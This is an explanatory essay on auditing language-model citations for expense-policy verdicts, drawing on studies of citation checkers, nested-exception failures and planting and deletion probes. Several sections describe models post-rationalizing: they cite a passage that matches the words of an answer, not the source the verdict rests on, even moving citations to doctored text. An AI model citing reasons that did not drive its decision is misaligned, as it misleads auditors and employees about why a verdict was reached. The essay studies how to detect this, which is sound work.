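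The structure of the policy may matter more than the timing. Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models that cited as they answered, giving each question about 20 documents. They scored citations only on questions the model answered correctly, so that a wrong answer could not count as a citation failure. When one document contained the answer, nearly all the models with at least three billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. On questions that required a chain of two to four documents, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of the documents needed, GPT-OSS-120B cited 74%, and Llama-3.1-8B cited 54%. The refusal of the 22:40 taxi depends on a chain like this, so these models could well reach the right verdict but cite only some of the entries the auditor needs to check it.

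A model can also cite too much. In *Fine Grained Evaluation of LLMs-as-Judges*, Saha and Mitra (2026) asked two models to highlight the passages of Wikipedia articles that answered a search query. Human assessors had already highlighted "all, and only" the relevant text in the same articles, for 120 queries from 2009 and 2010. Llama-3.1-8B highlighted more than half of the article in about 81% of the 2009 cases. With its best set of examples, it found 72% of the text the humans had marked, but only 46% of the text it highlighted was also marked by them. GPT-4.1-mini, a larger model from OpenAI, did better overall. With its most precise set of examples, it found 71% of the text the humans had marked, and 62% of the text it highlighted was also marked by them.

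Highlighting a whole article would capture all the relevant text, but the reader would still have to find it. Citing all five entries for the taxi claim would have the same problem. Saha and Mitra found that precision tended to be lowest where only a small part of a long article was relevant, and that it also fell when the relevant text was in several separate places. For GPT-4.1-mini, using one set of examples, it dropped from 62% on single passages to 50% on scattered ones in the 2009 collection. Neither model is current, but Saha and Mitra also tried GPT-5 and a DeepSeek reasoning model in preliminary runs, and these also often failed to mark the exact text. Numbered entries make the task easier because the model doesn't have to decide where a passage begins and ends, but this only helps if the entries are short. An auditor given a valid citation to "Section 4, Travel" may still have to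 search two pages.

### A second model as the checker

A company with thousands of claims a month can't have people check every claim against the policy, so it may ask another language model to check the citations. It is uncertain how reliable such checkers are. Buchmann and Gurevych avoided them, citing earlier work in which their accuracy fell to around 50% in complex cases.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the task. They built one long report on 25 topics, containing 624 claims, each paired with a cited web page. They then introduced errors into about 60% of the claims, such as wrong dates, reversed causes and exaggerations. One claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The page is relevant to the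 claim but contradicts it, so each model had to judge relevance and factual support separately. Six models produced the reference labels, and a human reviewer checked all of them and resolved disagreements.

Leung and colleagues summarize accuracy with the F1 score. If TP is the number of good citations accepted, FP the number of bad ones accepted and FN the number of good ones rejected, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

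The eight models scored between 0.649 and 0.750 on factual support, and their margins of error all overlapped. These scores alone give little reason to choose one model over another as a checker.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on factual support | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| Good citations rejected | 18% | 47% |
| Bad citations accepted | about 14% | about 2% |

The last row is calculated from the others. Only 18.4% of the citations, or about 115, should have been accepted. GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 94 of these. Given its F1 of 0.671, it must also have accepted about 71 of the 509 bad ones. GPT-OSS-120B accepted fewer of both, with 61 good citations and about 12 bad ones.

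Which of the two is better depends on what happens to the rejected cases. Suppose the company's model decides 1,000 claims, 950 of its verdicts have good support, and the same error rates apply. GPT-5.4-mini would send about 217 verdicts to a person, including 43 of the 50 that lack good support. GPT-OSS-120B would send about 495, including 49 of the 50. Catching those six extra errors would require about 280 more manual reviews. That could be worth it for refusals that cost an employee hundreds of pounds, but probably not for a £12 taxi fare.

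The rates may well be different on an expenses policy, because Leung and colleagues used a single document full of planted errors, and a five-entry policy is much shorter than a web page. Two of the eight checkers had also helped to produce the reference labels. Encouragingly, the checkers rejected about 86% of the subtlest planted edits and nearly all of the plain negations, so their more common error was rejecting good citations. Price was a poor guide to quality, even though the most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest. A company would do better to have people label a few hundred of its own verdicts, then count how often each candidate checker accepts bad citations and rejects good ones.

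### A true sentence and advice that goes too far

Even an accurate checker can fail if the company gives it the wrong statement to check. In the legal example discussed under premise 1, a user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks a chatbot whether he has 30 days to appeal. The chatbot says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which sets that limit for ordinary civil cases. The sentence about the 30-day limit is true, but the advice is wrong because, as Taranukhin and Shwartz point out, Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

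If the user had lost to a private company instead, the same answer with the same citation would have been correct. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore define warrant as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a context k, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. The authority must exist, support the claim, apply in that context, be in force on the relevant date, and have the legal status the answer gives it. In the expenses case, E2 helps the employee at 22:40, when no shuttle is running, but not at 21:40, although its wording is the same.

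Taranukhin and Shwartz illustrated the point with six legal questions and three answers to each, which they wrote by hand. One answer to each question applied a default rule and drew on a real source on the right topic. All six would pass a check that the source exists and is relevant, but only the one about the private company was warranted. Another question asked whether an old Supreme Court test for abortion restrictions still applied in 2026, and the default answer described the test accurately without mentioning that the Court had overruled it. Because the questions were designed to produce such failures, the five failures out of six don't indicate how often real systems fail this way. They do show that a set of answers can pass the checks that are easiest to automate and still be mostly wrong.

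An auditor can test a model with pairs of cases that differ in one fact, like the agency and the private company. The company could submit the taxi claim twice, once with a 21:40 departure and once with a 22:40 departure, with no shuttle in either case, and compare the citations. If the model cites E2 both times, it has matched the entry to the topic of late taxis without applying its condition.

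The auditor should also give the checker the verdict itself, with the facts, as the statement to test. "E2 exempts journeys starting after 22:00" is true, but confirming it doesn't show that the verdict is right. The checker should instead test "This employee's taxi left at 21:40, so under E2 the company must pay", which fails because the taxi left before 22:00. This test is not enough for the deadline in the veterans' case, because a checker that reads only the cited Rule 4(a)(1)(A) will not see the 60 days in Rule 4(a)(1)(B).

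## What the citations leave out

The 60-day limit in the veterans' case was in a provision that the chatbot hadn't cited, and an expenses verdict can go wrong in the same way. In the verdict "reimburse, citing E2 and E4" on the 22:40 taxi, both entries are real and fit the facts if the fare was reasonable. An auditor who reads only those two entries will probably approve the verdict.

The verdict leaves out E3, which overturns it because the shuttle was running. This assumes the company has ruled that the ban outranks E4; conflicts that no entry resolves are a separate problem. Neither E2 nor E4 mentions a shuttle, so the auditor can't find the mistake by rereading them.

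### Conclusions that another entry can overturn

In a deductive argument, extra premises can't undo the conclusion. If every taxi is a vehicle and this is a taxi, then it is a vehicle, whatever else we learn about it. Logicians call this property monotony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) defines it for sets of premises Σ and Σ′ and a conclusion φ, where ⊢ means that the premises support the conclusion:

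If Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ

Much ordinary reasoning doesn't have this property. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we infer that Tweety flies, and we withdraw the inference when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. This kind of reasoning is *defeasible*, meaning that the premises support the conclusion but further information can defeat it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that law depends heavily on it. For example, an exceptional circumstance can defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the agreement meets the standard definition of one.

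The taxi claim shows how unstable a defeasible conclusion can be. The verdict changes every time we take another entry into account.

| Entries taken into account | Verdict on the 22:40 taxi |
|---|---|
| E4 | Reimburse |
| E4 and E1 | Refuse |
| E4, E1 and E2 | Reimburse |
| E4, E1, E2 and E3 | Refuse |

Premise 2 is necessary because policies have exceptions, and an uncited entry may contain one. If policies were monotonic, a sound argument from the cited entries would remain sound whatever the rest of the document contained, and the auditor could safely ignore the uncited entries.

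An auditor can't solve this problem by reading the cited entries more closely. At a second company whose policy is identical except that it has no E3, "reimburse, citing E2 and E4" would be the right verdict. The auditors at both companies would see the same verdict, the same facts and the same two entries, so any method that uses only these must give the same result at both companies and be wrong at one of them.

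Omitted entries can also be hard to recognise. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to accept the opposite conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case. If the taxi was a personal convenience, E5 rebuts the argument for payment because it forbids reimbursement directly. E3 only undercuts that argument, by disabling E2. An auditor who searches the policy for grounds to refuse will notice E1 and E5 but could easily miss E3, which doesn't mention reimbursement.

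Checking the uncited entries one at a time can also mislead. Suppose the model correctly refuses the fare but cites only E1. If the auditor adds E2 to the argument, the refusal seems wrong until the auditor also adds E3. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung gave a general account of this in 1995, in which a set of arguments is acceptable only if its members don't conflict and it counters every argument that attacks one of them. A refusal that cites E1 and E3 meets this standard because E3 counters the attack from E2. If the refusal cites only E1, the outcome is still right, but the employee could reasonably reply that she travelled after 22:00.

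The company could prevent some of these mistakes by redrafting. If E2 read "E1 does not apply to journeys starting after 22:00, unless a company shuttle was available", anyone who looked up E2 would see the shuttle condition. A cross-reference to E3 would help too. This is easy with five entries, but long documents have too many exceptions to repeat everywhere they matter, and drafters can't foresee every exception they will later add.

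### Vouching and tracing

Financial auditors solve a similar problem by changing where the check begins. To find false items, they use *vouching*, which means starting with an item in the ledger and checking it against evidence, for example by asking a customer to confirm a debt. To find missing items, they use *tracing*, which means starting with evidence outside the ledger, such as a supplier's statement, and looking for the matching item in the ledger.

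Ciferi's *What is the completeness assertion?* uses the example of the notes a warehouse makes when goods arrive. Each note from late December should lead to an unpaid bill in the year-end accounts. If nobody recorded the bill for one delivery, the auditor can find the gap from the warehouse note, but not by inspecting the bills in the accounts. Fieldguide, a vendor to audit firms, says most standard audit procedures start from the ledger. The citation checks described so far have the same bias, since they all start from the entries the model cited.

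In an expenses audit, the verdict and its citations are the record, and the policy and the facts of the claim are the evidence. To vouch for "reimburse, citing E2 and E4", an auditor looks up those two entries, and both pass. To trace, the auditor checks whether each of the five entries applies and, if it does, whether the verdict accounts for it.

| Entry | Does its condition hold? | Cited? | What the auditor finds |
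|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Yes, the claim is for a taxi fare | No | The verdict depends on E2 to lift this ban |
| E2 | Yes, the journey began at 22:40 | Yes | It lifts the ban unless something cancels it |
| E3 | Yes, a shuttle was running | No | It cancels E2, so the verdict fails |
| E4 | Yes, if the fare was reasonable | Yes | It supports payment, but the ban outranks it |
| E5 | Someone has to judge | No | If it applies, it is another reason to refuse |

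An auditor can also start from the facts in the record and check whether the cited entries cover them. The claim record mentions a taxi, a late departure, a client and a shuttle, and the cited entries cover everything except the shuttle, so the auditor has good reason to look for an entry about shuttles. This check is quicker than reading a long policy, but it will raise some false alarms because records contain many irrelevant facts.

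Tracing is easier here than in accounting in one respect, because the expenses policy has exactly five entries and anyone can read them all, whereas a financial auditor can never be sure of having seen every supplier's statement. The auditor may still lack some of the facts, since the claim form may not mention the shuttle. But an auditor who reads E3 will notice that this fact is missing, which vouching for E2 and E4 would not have revealed.

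### When the model says that no entry applies

Suppose an employee claims £90 for a visa, and the model returns "refuse, because no entry covers this visa fee". That reason is about the whole policy, so the model has no single entry to cite. The auditor can check it only by reading all five of the policy's entries.

In this case the claim may well be false. If the employee needed the visa to visit a client abroad, the fee could be a reasonable cost of meeting a client, which E4 covers. A search for the word "visa" would not find E4. To establish that a policy does not address an expense, an auditor has to consider what its general terms include as well as the items it names.

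Even when a policy really doesn't address a cost, reaching a verdict requires a further assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a travel agent who searches a database for direct flights from Oshkosh to Minsk, finds none, and tells the client that there are none. The agent has tacitly assumed that the database lists every flight, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. An unlisted cost is refused if an expenses policy lists everything the company pays for, but payable if the policy lists everything the company won't pay for. The five entries include both kinds of cost and don't specify which list is meant to be complete. The rule engine refuses the visa fee only because its programmer made "reimburse" something the program has to prove.

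The company could add a sixth entry, E6: "The company does not reimburse any cost that no other entry covers." This makes refusal the default and gives the model an entry to cite. But a refusal under E6 still depends on the claim that E1 to E5 don't cover the fee. That claim is the doubtful part of the verdict, and a checker can't test it by confirming that E6 exists and is quoted exactly.

### A test of nested exceptions

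The nested-exceptions study by Simpson and colleagues, in its July 2026 version, is the most direct evidence on how often models lose track of a rule like E3. It has 225 scenarios in four domains. Two domains cover real requirements for British naturalisation, one on knowledge of life in the UK (56 scenarios) and one on the English language (43). The other two use texts written for the study, a statute on certifying spacecraft crews (68) and a construction insurance policy (58). Each model received the full text of the rules and a list of the facts as labelled values. It answered whether the applicant was eligible or the claim was covered, and gave its reasoning. The researchers usually ran each scenario three times and took the majority answer.

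All the leading models that Simpson and colleagues tested on the two naturalisation requirements got every scenario right. These rules offer several routes to qualify but, unlike the spacecraft statute, don't nest one exception inside another. The statute requires 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence, and exempts applicants aged 60 or over, but an orbital mission removes that exemption. A separate veterans' exemption covers anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours, regardless of age or mission. An applicant aged 59 with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualifies, yet Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant on every run. Simpson and colleagues think the models treated the veterans' exemption as if it depended on age.

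After Opus 4.6 failed seven spacecraft scenarios in March 2026, the researchers reran each one ten times, and the model gave no correct answer in the 70 trials. If every trial had the same chance of success, that chance was below about 4.2%, with 95% confidence. A company that reran a doubtful verdict and took the majority would have got the same wrong answer.

By April, most of these failures had disappeared. The researchers used the same prompt, test software and model names, and no provider had announced a new version.

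| Model | Rules | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Insurance | 46 of 58 | 65 of 74 |

The April insurance test included 16 extra scenarios, so its totals are not directly comparable with March's. Sonnet's drop of two could easily be chance, but Opus 4.6 had failed so consistently in March that chance is a poor explanation for its improvement. If an expenses department had tested its model on shuttle cases in March, its result would have been outdated a month later. The change was mostly for the better, but the department would have had no notice of it, or of a change for the worse.

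Simpson and colleagues also tried to correct the March failures by changing the prompt to warn Opus 4.6 about chains of exceptions and tell it to evaluate each exemption independently. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but wrongful acceptances rose from none to 20, and accuracy fell from 89.7% to 64.7%. Some of the wrongly accepted applicants had 499 flight hours instead of 500, and others claimed an age exemption despite going on orbital missions, which remove it. The advice to consider every exemption made Opus 4.6 overlook the conditions that cancel exemptions. GPT-5.4 made only one error with the same prompt. The researchers tested only one wording in detail, so another might have worked.

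The newer models could still miss a condition in harder cases. For the April version, the researchers wrote 20 more insurance scenarios that combined several complications. In one, a large building project qualified for extra cover, but the claim had already failed an earlier condition. Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in its default setting all accepted the claim. GPT-5.4 correctly rejected it when set to reason before answering. The mistake resembles "reimburse, citing E2 and E4", since in both cases a favourable provision applies to the facts but another provision makes it irrelevant.

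The rule engine comes from the researchers' own company, Aethis. It agreed with the answer key in all 225 scenarios, but the key for this comparison was the set of rules that the researchers had encoded for the engine. The perfect score therefore shows that the engine executes its rules consistently, not that the rules capture the law. An immigration solicitor wrote the naturalisation scenarios, but no insurance professional checked the insurance ones. The study also scored only the final answers, not citations, so we can't tell from it how often a model cited the wrong provisions but still reached the right verdict.

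For outside evidence, Simpson and colleagues tested their system on 949 cases from nine tasks in LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. A language model answered specific questions about each case, and the engine applied the encoded rules to those answers. The system was right in 94.8% of cases, compared with 91.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 92.6% for Opus 4.7 working alone. GPT-5.4 scored only 63%, but much of that gap came from the prompt format. On one task, its accuracy rose from 54% to 93% when the researchers removed the worked examples.

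The researchers chose three of the nine tasks because the rules suited their engine, and they refined their instructions to the system using the full test sets for those tasks. They drew the other six at random, and on those the engine's lead over the two Claude models was too small to rule out chance. The engine's clearest advantage is on rules with several interacting parts, the kind that matters for the taxi claim, but this result depends on 99 cases from tasks the researchers picked.

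### A ruling on every entry

To keep the model from leaving out E3, the company could require it to rule on all five entries before it gives a verdict. For each entry, the model would state whether it applies, which fact decides this, and what effect the entry has. A script can confirm that there are five rulings. If the model gets the shuttle wrong, it has to write something like "E3 does not apply, because no shuttle was available". This is a false statement instead of an omission, so an auditor can catch it by vouching, in this case by checking the timetable. An auditor can also check verdicts of silence, because the model has to support "no entry covers this visa fee" with five rulings, and the auditor can see that the one on E4 is doubtful.

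Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested a close analogue of this idea. A judge model compared an answer with a reference text and labelled the answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. An accurate answer that left out part of the reference counted as only partially supported. Zhang compared four ways of prompting the judge:

- Split the answer into claims and check each against the reference.
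- Judge the answer as a whole, using a rubric that mentions both correctness and completeness.
- Split the reference into claims and check whether the answer covers each one.
- Split both.

The first method resembles vouching, and the third resembles tracing. Zhang used 200 questions from each of three datasets. On ASQA and QAMPARI, where the faulty answers were incomplete, judging the whole answer was more accurate than splitting it. Splitting did slightly better on TruthfulQA, where the faulty answers were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference. How well a judge finds omissions by breaking a judgment into parts depends on which text it breaks up. The table gives the percentage of correct labels on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts.

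| Judge | Split the answer | Judge as a whole | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |

GPT-4.1 recognised 87% of the incomplete answers as incomplete when it split the reference, but only 16% when it split the answer. Zhang's explanation is that a list of an answer's claims doesn't include what the answer leaves out. Splitting both texts was less accurate than splitting the reference alone, which suggests that the company should ask for the rulings and the check on citations in separate steps.

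These results probably overstate how well splitting the reference works. Zhang made the incomplete ASQA answers by keeping the first half of the expected answers, so this method performed almost exactly the check that the labels required. On 60 examples that Zhang labelled by hand, the order reversed, and splitting the reference came last for every judge. In nine of them, Zhang accepted an answer that was true but not exhaustive, such as one that dated the ratification of the 13th Amendment but left out its passage through Congress. In another test, on answers written by language models, judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of the answers that were supposed to be complete. Some of those answers really were incomplete, but the method seems prone to reject answers for harmless omissions.

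An expenses audit needs a standard between these two. A verdict on a taxi can leave out an entry about hotel minibars, but leaving out E3 matters a great deal. For each omitted entry, the auditor should state whether it would change the verdict, and treat the omission as a fault only if it would.

A short policy requires only a modest number of extra tokens. Splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens than judging as a whole on ASQA, and 63% to 69% more on QAMPARI, where the answers are long lists and the extra work brought almost no gain in accuracy. The number of rulings grows with the document. If each takes 30 tokens, the expenses policy needs 150 tokens per claim, and a handbook with 200 entries needs 6,000. Someone also has to read the rulings, or at least a sample of them. A company with a long handbook could first use software to select the entries that might be relevant,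 but the software could leave out a relevant entry, and no one could tell from the rulings.

Interactions between entries are a harder problem. The references in Zhang's study had no exceptions, so a missing item made an answer less complete but never made a right answer wrong. In the expenses policy, a model can correctly decide that E1, E2, E3 and E4 all apply and still combine them wrongly. Prompting Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently had a similar weakness. Judging one rule at a time did help with exceptions in SafePyramid, where the researchers had already assembled the related rules.

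The company could also ask for a ruling on every pair of entries. A document with n entries has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for the expenses policy but 528 for a policy with 33 rules. Some interactions, such as the taxi chain, also involve three entries at once. It is more practical to write the links into the policy, as E2 and E3 do by naming the entries they modify, and to have the model follow each chain to its end.

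A verdict may also fail to follow from the rulings printed above it. In *What makes the whole?*, Bhat and Varma test whether a judge's overall score for a text can be reconstructed from its scores for separate qualities. The company can run a stricter version of this test, because the rulings on E1 to E3 settle whether the taxi ban applies. If the model rules that all three apply but then pays the fare on the grounds that the ban no longer holds, a short program can detect the contradiction.

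That program could also produce the verdict itself. The model would decide whether each entry's condition holds, and code would combine the answers. Simpson and colleagues used their engine this way on LegalBench. On 94 questions about hearsay evidence, Sonnet 4.6 was right 76.6% of the time by itself and 90.4% of the time when the engine combined its answers. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 83.0% and 86.2%, so the stronger model gained less. Employees could still dispute how the company had encoded the entries, as with any rule engine. The code also can't correct a wrong ruling from the model, so if the model wrongly decided that no shuttle was available, the program would pay the fare.

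## Whether the verdict was based on the cited entry

Suppose the model refuses the claim for the 22:40 taxi, cites E1 and E3, and rules correctly on all five entries. The cited entries support the refusal, and the model has left nothing out. It might still have refused because the claim came from the sales team, or because it learned in training that companies dislike paying for late taxis. Premise 3 holds only if E1 and E3 were among the causes of the refusal, and an auditor can't establish that by rereading the policy.

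### Having a reason and acting on it

Philosophers have long studied the same gap in human belief, where someone can have a good reason for a belief but hold it for a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines the basing relation as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. For example, a manager who has read E3 knows the shuttle was running, which is a good reason to refuse the fare, but he might refuse it because he dislikes the employee.

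According to most accounts of the basing relation, a belief rests on a reason only if the reason causes or sustains the belief. In 1971 the philosopher Keith Lehrer challenged this view with a story about a superstitious lawyer. The lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer consults the cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth murder, and he believes them. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves the same thing. He sees that the argument works, but he so badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found that the argument could not have convinced him by itself. Only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer thought the lawyer could still know that his client is innocent, which would mean that a reason can justify a belief without causing it.

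Alvin Goldman replied in 1979 that he found the example unconvincing. When he clearly imagined a lawyer who believed solely because of the cards, it seemed wrong to him to say that the lawyer knew anything or had a justified belief.

An auditor doesn't have to settle this dispute. The argument is a good defence of the client whatever the lawyer's motives, just as E1 and E3 are a good defence of the refusal. But anyone who wants to predict what the lawyer will believe about his next client should ask about the cards. Lehrer's example depends on the argument not being the cause of the lawyer's belief, so it doesn't support premise 3 even if Lehrer is right about knowledge.

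Other philosophers drop the causal requirement. On one account that Bondy (2017) lists in *Epistemic basing relation*, a belief is based on a reason if the reason seems to the believer to be a good one. Another account appeals to what people would say if asked for their reasons. A citation would automatically pass this second test, because it is what the model outputs when asked for reasons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that shows why endorsing a reason is not enough to base a belief on it. Ezekiel, a cult member, believes whatever his leader tells him. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for all his other beliefs, and Ezekiel accepts this. It would be odd to conclude that those beliefs are now based on his belief in God. Similarly, a model that agrees E3 is a good reason to refuse may not have used E3 when it refused.

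Bondy also describes a dispositional account, under which a person's belief is based on a reason, roughly, if they would revise or give up the belief if they lost the reason. An auditor can easily test this on a language model by deleting an entry from the prompt and running the claim again, whereas it is hard to test on people, who can't forget an argument on request.

### The planting probe

The best-known experiment on citations adds text instead of deleting it. Wallat and colleagues ran it on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents. Their probe has four steps.

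1. The model receives a question and five retrieved passages, and writes an answer with citations.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered passage in its input.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

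Wallat and colleagues add a stray phrase to the end of a passage and check whether the model cites that passage. The phrase is not evidence for anything, so they reason that if the answer stays the same, a faithful citation should too. They treat a citation to the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization, in which the model answers from memory and then looks for a matching passage.

When the phrase was planted in a randomly chosen passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate rose to 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and to 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These percentages cover only the runs in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time.

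The paper summarizes this result as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". The 57% is how often Command R+ cited a passage that the researchers had doctored to attract a citation, in the condition where the doctoring worked best. It is not the share of the model's everyday citations that are unfaithful.

### A reproduction with a control

In September 2026 Khan and Bhuyan reported a reproduction on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required the model to end each sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most characters, appended them to a passage that the sentence hadn't cited, and ran the question again.

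In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

They also added a control that the original study lacked. Any change to the input might alter the citations, so they compared each altered run with a run on the same passages without the planted words:

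attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main test, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the planted words restores the original input. Because the model always chooses the most probable next token, it then repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage.

The control matters when the researchers planted words in a passage that the model already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage in 100% of the control runs, because the researchers selected it for having a citation. Counting any citation to the passage gave rates between 79% and 90%, but these rates don't measure the effect of the planted words. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, the attributable rate was between 10.6% and 19.7%.

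Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model to search for information. The training rewarded these models mainly for correct final answers. The table gives the attributable rate, in percent, for words planted in a retrieved passage that the sentence had not cited.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
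| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan give a pooled rate of 10.7%, which they call exploratory because it was not in their plan. Adding up the base model's counts gives 170 of 1,987 sentences, or 8.6%, so they must have weighted the results differently. The differences between datasets are more informative than either average. The rate on web text was less than a third of the rate on any Wikipedia set, and Khan and Bhuyan couldn't tell whether the type of text or the longer answers explained this. These rates may not apply to a company's expenses policy.

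Training on correct answers brought no detectable improvement. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, and the only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did three points worse than the base model on RAGTruth. This is unsurprising because the training never penalized a wrong citation. However, the three models had learned to run their own searches, and here they received five fixed passages, so the result may not hold when they search for themselves.

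These rates are far below 57%, and differences in how the studies counted explain only part of the gap. Khan and Bhuyan included every run, whether or not the original words reappeared. The words reappeared in 60% to 74% of their control runs, so counting only the runs where they reappeared would raise a rate of 14% to perhaps 23%. The citation format probably matters too. Command R+ could attach several sources to one phrase, so it could cite the doctored passage in addition to the real source. The Qwen model had to drop the real source to cite the doctored one. The two models also differ in size and training, and neither study can separate the effects of these differences.

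### What a moved citation shows

The Heath Ledger case shows that the model's choice of citation can depend on where certain words appear. At least three explanations fit this result, so it doesn't show that the model answered from memory.

- The model already knew that Ledger played the Joker and looked for any passage that contained the words.
- The model took the answer from the article about Ledger, then attached the wrong number to it.
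- The model followed its instruction to answer from the passages, and a passage that now contained "Heath Ledger plays the" seemed to qualify.

Only the first reading is post-rationalization as Wallat and colleagues describe it. On the second, the answer came from a supplied document and only the citation was wrong. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge the third reading and say that they haven't checked by hand how often it applies. Wallat and colleagues concede that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer.

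Removing the article about Ledger would help separate these explanations. If the model still named him without it, the model could answer from memory. If the model usually failed to name him, the article had probably supplied the answer the first time, regardless of which entry number the model cited. The planting probe therefore tests the citation, whereas premise 3 also concerns the verdict.

Even when a citation does not move to the doctored passage, the model may not have relied on the passage it cited. About 86% of the base model's citations on NQ did not move, but some of those answers may also have come from memory, with a citation to the passage that happened to match best.

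Evidence from inside a model points to the same separation between answering and citing. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered short factual questions with one document in its prompt. In one run the document was relevant ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"), and in a matching run it was an unrelated fact. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how this changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. If L is that preference, the effect of a patch is

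score = (L_patched − L_unrelated) / (L_relevant − L_unrelated)

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the preference for citing.

Many components influenced whether the model cited the document. Early in the network, the model matched "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question, and this match strongly affected whether it later cited the document. Van Dort and Heuss expected that if citing depended on having used the document to answer, the internal representation at the answer would be among the most decisive influences, but it was not. They could also change the citations with little effect on the answers. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on accuracy. Weakening another set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a minor loss of accuracy.

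Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing and answering can be separate processes. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because they did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not measure how much the two processes overlap. They also studied only one small model. But the name matching suggests a risk for the taxi claim. The claim and E3 both contain the word "shuttle", which might be enough for a model to cite E3 even if E3 did not influence the refusal.

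### The deletion test

To find out whether E3 influenced the refusal, an auditor can remove it and see how often the model still refuses. For a verdict v, a case x, a reference document D and an entry e,

reliance on e = P(v | x, D) − P(v | x, D without e)

Each probability is the share of repeated runs in which the model returns that verdict. Suppose the model refuses the 22:40 taxi in 18 of 20 runs with the full policy and in 5 of 20 runs without E3. Its reliance on E3 is then 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. With so few runs the estimate is rough, but its 95% interval, from about 0.35 to 0.81, is well above zero.

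A negative value means the entry made the verdict less likely. If the auditor deletes E2, the late-night exception, the model should refuse at least as often as before, so reliance on E2 should be zero or negative. A strongly positive value would suggest that the model had misread E2 as a ban on late journeys.

The test measures the model's tendency to refuse, but the employee wants to know about one refusal. If we assume that deleting E3 never turns a payment into a refusal, about 5 of the 18 refusals in the example would have happened without E3, and the other 13 depended on it. The auditor still can't tell which group the employee's refusal belongs to. If the company sets the model to give the same output every time, each probability of refusal is 0 or 1, so the test can miss an entry that made the refusal more likely without being decisive. An auditor who can see the model's token probabilities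 can measure these smaller effects directly.

Deleting an entry can also change more than the auditor intends. Without E1, the policy still contains two entries about exceptions to a rule that no longer exists, and the model might react to that inconsistency. Khan and Bhuyan's control suggests comparing the deletion with an edit that shouldn't matter, such as rewording E3 without changing its meaning. If the rewording also makes refusals much rarer, the model is sensitive to edits in general.

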